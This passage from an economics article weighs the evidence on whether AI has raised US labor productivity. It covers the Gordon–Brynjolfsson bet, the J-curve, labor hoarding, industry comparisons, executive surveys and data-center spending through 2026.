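(39 × 1.8% − 26 × 2.2%) ÷ 13 = 5.4% − (2 × 2.2%) = 1.0% a year

Gordon would therefore lose the bet even if productivity grew from now on as his book forecasts. Productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

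Gordon could still win the bet. By his own measure, productivity grew only 0.5% a year from 2010 to 2012, and another slump like that would be enough if it lasted. Downward revisions could also help him, because each 0.1 percentage point taken off average growth so far adds 0.2 points to the rate Brynjolfsson needs from then on. In March 2026, however, BLS (2026) lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised measured productivity. Together with a new quarter of data, this revision lifted average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. By August the average was back to 2.1%.

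The pandemic makes the choice of starting point important when measuring productivity growth. Productivity jumped at an annual rate of 10.6% in the second quarter of 2020, according to investingLive's *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected* (2020). Much of that jump came from a change in who was working. Suppose a lawyer produces $100 of output an hour and a waiter produces $20, for an average of $60. If the restaurant closes, the average rises to $100, although the lawyer produces no more an hour than before. The average falls back to $60 when the waiter returns.

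In data through the third quarter of 2025, The Productivity Institute found that productivity had grown 2.0% a year since the end of 2019 but only 1.3% a year since the first quarter of 2021, so about half of the total gain came in the first five quarters. The average from early 2021 is misleadingly low because many low-wage workers were not yet back at work then. The bet starts just before the jump, so it gives a fairer comparison. But the figures in between are too distorted to show when the lasting gains arrived, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to them.

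Brynjolfsson can win the bet without showing that AI caused the productivity growth. His business partner Daniel Rock, who also expects him to win, thinks the AI now appearing in the statistics is mostly the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up. A win for Brynjolfsson also wouldn't show that Yardeni was right. Brynjolfsson wins at an average of 1.8%, which would take growth of just over 1.0% in the remaining years, and that would fall far short of Yardeni's forecast.

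### Solow's remark and the electric motor

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the productivity paradox. In February 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, made a similar point about AI: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, 2026).

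One explanation is that the technology is still a small part of the economy. Gordon cites work by Daniel Sichel and others showing that in the 1970s and 1980s computers made up too little of the country's capital to affect overall growth much. AI may be at a similar stage. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that it was involved in only about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026.

The economic historian Paul David offered another explanation in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), a study of how American factories adopted electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners built multistory factories and crowded the machines around the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else. They saved some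 fuel but still had to turn the whole shaft to run even a few machines.

The large gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up cheaper single-story buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings and new ways of working, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still ran. Manufacturing productivity took off only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations.

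David's account fills a gap in Yardeni's comparison by explaining how inventions from the 1880s could produce a boom in the 1920s, which Yardeni's 2020 briefings did not do. But a similar delay, counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, would put the AI boom decades after Yardeni's deadline. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that AI's benefits will arrive much faster than electricity's did, because using AI takes no specialized hardware or skills. That removes only part of the delay, because factory owners could buy a motor long before they had worked out how to rebuild their factories around it.

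### The J-curve

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Chad Syverson applied this reasoning to AI before generative AI existed. Software mislabeled over 30% of the photos in a standard test in 2010 and fewer than 5% by 2016, yet productivity growth remained slow. They considered whether AI was overrated, whether the statistics were missing its benefits, and whether a few firms were gaining at others' expense, but they thought the delay in reorganizing work was the most important cause.

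They later called the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Official statistics count a company's spending on machines and software as investment, but they mostly leave out the time its staff spend on training and reorganization. The company looks less productive while it does this work and more productive once the work begins to raise output.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100 of output an hour. In the first year it assigns 10 of them to train colleagues and redesign the work around AI. The other 90 still produce $100 each, so measured output per hour falls 10%, to $90. If the work of those 10 is worth what they used to produce, actual productivity hasn't changed. The next year the 10 return to their usual jobs, and the new system lets all 100 employees produce $110 each. Measured productivity rises 22%, although actual productivity rises only 10%.

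The law firm Wilson Sonsini told Marketplace about a similar experience with an AI tool it had built to review cloud service contracts. Lawyers had to supervise the tool as they would a new employee, which could slow them down at first.

### What would count against the optimists

The J-curve can explain why a boom starts slowly, but a technology that never pays off also produces slow growth at first. Someone who attributes every weak figure to a delay can never be proved wrong. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, predicts that the boom will not appear in the data until companies stop cutting costs and "start building", but gives no date by which weak data would prove the prediction wrong.

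For the J-curve to hide one percentage point of growth in a year, uncounted investment in training and reorganization has to rise by about 1% of output. Steady investment, however large, lowers the level of measured output but not its growth rate, so hiding a point every year for five years requires a rise of 5% of output. If surveys of how employees spend their time found no increase on that scale, the J-curve could not be hiding a boom.

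Another test is to compare industries. EIG, a research group in Washington, notes that information, finance and professional services use AI most, while mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants use it least. If AI is raising productivity, growth should have picked up more in the first group. A single comparison could mislead, though, because the J-curve predicts that heavy users may do worse at first. Following the same companies over several years would be more convincing. If companies that finished reorganizing around AI by 2026 were producing no more per hour by 2030 than similar companies that had not, a delay would no longer be a good explanation for the missing gains.

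Yardeni forecast the official figures, so if they show growth of 2% for the rest of the decade, he will have been wrong, however much investment they leave out.

Gordon's view has a similar weakness, because he can describe any boom as another short revival. His forecast of 1.2% has been too low so far. It comes to about 1.5% when measured the same way as Yardeni's, and growth since 2019 has averaged 2.2%. But 2.2% is close to the average since 1947, so recent growth has not been unusually fast. EIG points out that past general-purpose technologies brought growth above 2.5% for a decade or longer. Even if Yardeni's boom began now and lasted through 2029, it would be less than half as long as the computer revival, which Gordon considers too brief to change his mind.

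## What US data through 2026 show

US productivity has grown faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s, though more slowly than Yardeni expects for the rest of the decade. Economists disagree about whether the faster growth will last and how much of it comes from AI.

### The rise since 2022

Nonfarm business productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as output rose 3.7% and hours worked rose 0.1%, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the year it grew 2.1%, below the 2.5% that Yardeni forecast for 2026.

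He could still turn out to be right. The fourth quarter of 2025, when productivity grew 1.8% according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, will soon drop out of the yearly comparison. Raising the yearly rate by 0.4 points takes a new quarter that is four times 0.4 points faster than the one it replaces:

1.8% + (4 × 0.4) = 3.4%

Yardeni therefore needs another quarter almost as strong as the third.

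A single quarter proves little, however. Output per hour rose about 0.9% in the third quarter, which is equivalent to an annual rate of 3.6%, so an error of a quarter of a percent in output or hours moves the published rate by a full point. BLS lowered its first estimate of growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 from 2.8% to 1.8%, and it raised the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. It will publish its revision of the third quarter on December 8, 2026.

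Averages over several years are more reliable. In an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Chad Syverson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, finds that productivity growth rose from 1.5% a year in the 2010s to 2.2% since mid-2022. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by Philip Luck in July, finds a larger rise. Luck directs the economics program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

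| | Earlier growth per year | Recent growth per year | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | 1.5% (2007–2019) | 2.2% (since late 2019) | 0.7 |
| Syverson | 1.5% (2010s) | 2.2% (since mid-2022) | 0.7 |
| Luck | 1.3% (2013–2019) | 2.4% (since 2022) | 1.1 |

Luck's and Syverson's figures differ by 0.2 percentage points at each end because they average over different years. Both find that growth has risen, but it remains well below the 3.0% to 3.5% that Yardeni expects after 2026.

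### Labor hoarding

Luck argues that the rise is probably temporary. Compared with 2013 to 2019, output growth barely changed, while growth in labor slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. If labor earns 60% of income, the standard method predicts that this slowdown would reduce output growth by about 0.8 points (0.6 × 1.3). Because output growth held up, the method counts about 0.8 points as extra TFP growth.

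Luck attributes this extra growth to companies reducing workers' hours without losing output, rather than to technology. The companies had kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, a practice economists call labor hoarding. A bakery that keeps ten workers when nine could do the job gets a one-time 11% rise in output per hour when the tenth leaves.

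Luck argues that the recent productivity figures look more like the jump after the 2009 recession, which came from job cuts, than the boom of 1995 to 2000, when output grew about 5% a year against a norm of about 3%. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output grew 2.5% and hours 0.2%, according to BLS's *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026). These figures fit Luck's argument, although Luck describes hours as falling and they were roughly flat.

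Luck's evidence for hoarding comes from comparing industries. Those that had kept the most surplus labor through 2021 had the sharpest slowdown in hours from 2022 on. This relationship held when Luck added measures of AI exposure.

But the comparison explains which industries slowed their use of labor, not which became more productive. An industry that lost customers after 2021 would also have cut hours. And if the 2021 data overstated an industry's hours, the industry would seem to have hoarded labor that year and shed it afterward, even if nothing had changed.

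The amount of hoarding needed is also large. An extra 0.7 to 1.1 points of growth a year since 2022 adds up to roughly 3% to 4%. To explain all of it, surplus workers would have had to account for about that share of all hours in 2022. Employers were advertising a record of about 12 million open jobs that year. Some companies may have kept surplus staff because hiring was so hard, but it is difficult to believe that hoarding on this scale was common across the economy.

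Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics, interviewed by Ho (2026) for *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy*, pointed to slow labor force growth as another possible reason for the slowdown in hours. If employers couldn't find more people, the missing hours would have been productive, and keeping output growing without them would be a real improvement in efficiency. Luck's explanation works only if the missing hours had been producing little.

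### Technology or harder work

Luck's other main evidence is utilization-adjusted TFP, which the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes. This measure removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. For example, when a half-empty restaurant fills up, its waiters serve more meals per hour even if the restaurant hasn't improved how it operates. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, utilization-adjusted TFP grew only 0.07%, while labor productivity grew about 2.5%.

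The San Francisco figure happens to match Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year, but his estimate covers only what AI will add. The San Francisco figure includes growth from all causes, so it implies that all technology combined barely improved efficiency that year.

This is a serious problem for the optimists, but one year's figure is weak evidence of a trend. The bank can't observe how hard people work, so it infers this from other data, such as the length of the workweek. Its adjustment may also remove some of the same growth as Luck's adjustment for hoarding, because when a company lets idle workers go, those who remain are busier on average.

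Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated the chance of a lasting change using a model in which productivity growth switches between a slow and a fast state. They put the probability of the fast state at 25% in the first quarter of 2026. Alberto Musalem, the bank's president, cited the estimate in the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* and argued that interest rate decisions need stronger evidence. The estimate came before the third quarter's stronger growth, but one good quarter shouldn't change the estimate much.

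The federal budget already depends on the answer. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, added the expected effect of AI on productivity to its baseline for the first time. According to CSIS, the CBO estimates that each 0.1 points of productivity growth changes federal borrowing by about $300 billion over ten years. Luck calculates that borrowing would be about $2.2 trillion higher if all the growth that came from slower hiring disappeared. By the CBO's rule, that corresponds to a loss of about 0.7 points:

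$2.2 trillion ÷ $0.3 trillion × 0.1 ≈ 0.7 points

Subtracting 0.7 points from Luck's 2.4% leaves growth of about 1.7%. That would be slightly above Gordon's forecast when measured the same way, and about half of what Yardeni expects.

### AI's share of the rise

The timing suggests something other than generative AI started the rise. Syverson dates it to mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, when spending on AI was still small relative to the economy. Americans had also been changing jobs and starting businesses more often since the pandemic, which could have moved workers to more productive companies.

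In November, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that AI's effect on total productivity appeared small so far and that the causes of the recent rise probably predated the spread of generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June, so it misses the latest growth in AI use. They still expect large and lasting effects later. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Pethokoukis (2026) accepts their finding and shares their optimism about the future.

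Any effect of AI would be hard to see, as a rough calculation shows. If AI was involved in 1.4% of all work by mid-2026, as estimated, the total TFP gain would be about 0.25%. With the extra capital that normally follows, labor productivity would rise by about 0.4% (0.25 ÷ 0.6). The faster growth since 2022 has raised labor productivity by 3% to 4%, so AI would account for around an eighth of the rise. Even if AI has had three times this effect, other factors would explain most of the rise.

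### Comparing industries

Luck tested six measures of industries' exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries' productivity accelerated through 2024.

Using data through 2025 and a Census Bureau survey of AI adoption, Syverson found a positive relationship between sectors' AI adoption and faster productivity growth, but it was too weak to rule out chance. Retail weakened it because productivity there accelerated sharply even though few retailers had adopted AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson warns against relying on this version, since there is no good reason to leave retail out. There are too few sectors to support a firm conclusion if dropping one changes the result this much.

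The two studies measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Syverson compares each sector's contribution to national productivity growth in 2007–2019 and 2019–2025. That contribution depends partly on the sector's size, which has nothing to do with AI. The later period also includes three years before ChatGPT's release. Luck's data stop in 2024, before most companies had begun to use AI agents. BLS added figures for 2025 to its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* on November 20, 2026, four months after Luck's study. Repeating the comparison with those figures would be a useful check.

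Two studies from the Federal Reserve System reach conclusions between Luck's and Syverson's. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the national increase, most of which came from a small group of industries. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, divided industries into three groups by exposure to AI. The most exposed group appeared to have the fastest growth, but trends in all three had stayed fairly steady over time, and AI can't explain growth that came before an industry adopted it.

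The information sector complicates these comparisons because it both sells and uses AI. When a bank buys AI software, national accounts add the sale to the software industry's output and subtract the cost from the bank's. The software industry may then look more productive even if the bank gained nothing.

### The case for an AI effect in 2025

Brynjolfsson reads the 2025 data more favorably. In a February 2026 Financial Times column, he estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% that year, nearly double its average over the previous decade, and argued that the benefits of AI were becoming visible. He co-founded Workhelix, which advises companies on using AI, so he has a financial interest in the question in addition to his bet with Gordon.

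His estimate was slightly too high. BLS later put growth at 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, and at 2.1% between the two years' averages. He had counted on strong growth in the fourth quarter, but output rose at an annual rate of only 1.5%.

In its March revision, BLS lowered its count of hours worked. Another economist, Alex Imas, wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that the new figures were showing signs of gains from AI. AI could have allowed companies to produce the same output in fewer hours, but the figures would look the same if Luck's explanation were correct. The revision strengthens the case that productivity rose but does not help identify the cause.

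### What companies report

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking managers directly. "Firm Data on AI", a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, draws on the answers of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who were asked the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* puts the share of firms using AI at 69%. Yet more than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years.

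The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or slightly less than 0.5 percentage points a year. Yardeni's forecast requires 1.0 to 1.5 points a year from all sources. The executives expected about half of the gain from AI to come from employing fewer people.

American executives were somewhat more positive in a separate survey by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*. They reported gains from AI and expected larger ones, although measured gains were smaller than they perceived. Most of the gains seemed to come from innovation and higher demand rather than cost cutting. Acemoglu's formula counts only cost savings on existing tasks, so his estimate misses much of the benefit if the executives are right about its source.

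St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) covered nearly 490,000 earnings calls and found that companies increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity, though executives have a reason to sound optimistic to investors. One of the study's authors suggested that real gains might be missing from the official data, according to Lichtenberg (2026).

### How gains on single tasks get lost

Experiments regularly find that AI speeds up individual tasks, yet most executives see no effect. Soto and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the rest of the work may not keep up. Suppose a software team writes ten features a week and its reviewers can check ten. If AI helps the programmers write 13, the team still releases ten until it finds a way to review more. An experiment that timed the programmers would show a 30% gain, even though the company's output hadn't changed.

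Light use is another explanation. A firm counts as an AI user even if only a few employees use AI to draft emails. If AI saves 30% of the labor on 2% of a firm's work, the firm's labor needs fall by only 0.6%, which few executives would notice over three years.

Official statistics can also miss gains. In many services, statisticians estimate output from revenue, adjusted for prices. If a law firm uses AI to prepare contracts in half the time and halves its fee, its output will appear to fall unless the price data capture the lower fee, even though its clients get the same contracts. This could hide some of AI's effect, but price statistics for services have always been imperfect, so the errors would have to be growing to explain a missing acceleration.

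### Data centers and profits

AI first affects GDP through construction. A company that builds a data center adds to demand immediately by hiring builders and buying equipment, but output per hour elsewhere rises only if customers later use the computers to produce more. By mid-2026, some Federal Reserve officials saw clearer evidence of higher demand than of widespread productivity gains, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

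This spending adds less to GDP than the amount spent because some of the equipment is imported. If an American company buys $100 million of servers from abroad, investment rises by $100 million, but so do imports, which are subtracted in calculating GDP. The purchase itself adds nothing to GDP, though installing the servers does. Soto and colleagues found that spending on software, computers and data centers contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through early 2026, but that imports offset much of that contribution in some quarters.

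Data centers also compete with other investment. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that they push interest rates up, but that weaker housing investment has offset this so far. Carollo and colleagues found that the buildout had so far raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to increase overall inflation, which Yardeni expects productivity to hold down.

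Once data centers are running, they can raise labor productivity through capital deepening, but the size of the gain depends on whether customers find the computing worth paying for.

AI would have to produce large gains to justify the spending. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion a year on data centers for American customers, the equipment lasts five years, and investors want a 10% return. After five years, the companies would need about $1 trillion a year to replace worn-out equipment and about $300 billion a year for their investors. That is around 4% of US GDP, before electricity and salaries. If customers' extra output had to cover that amount, AI would need to add about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth for five years, close to the low end of the acceleration Yardeni expects. Foreign customers would reduce the gain required in the United States. The spending shows that companies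 are betting on gains of roughly this size, but they could be wrong.

Profits are no better as evidence, because they can grow without any change in output per hour. Labor's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Times of Oman. If labor's share falls from 54% to 53%, the share left for profits and other capital income rises from 46% to 47%, which increases capital income by about 2% even if output stays the same.
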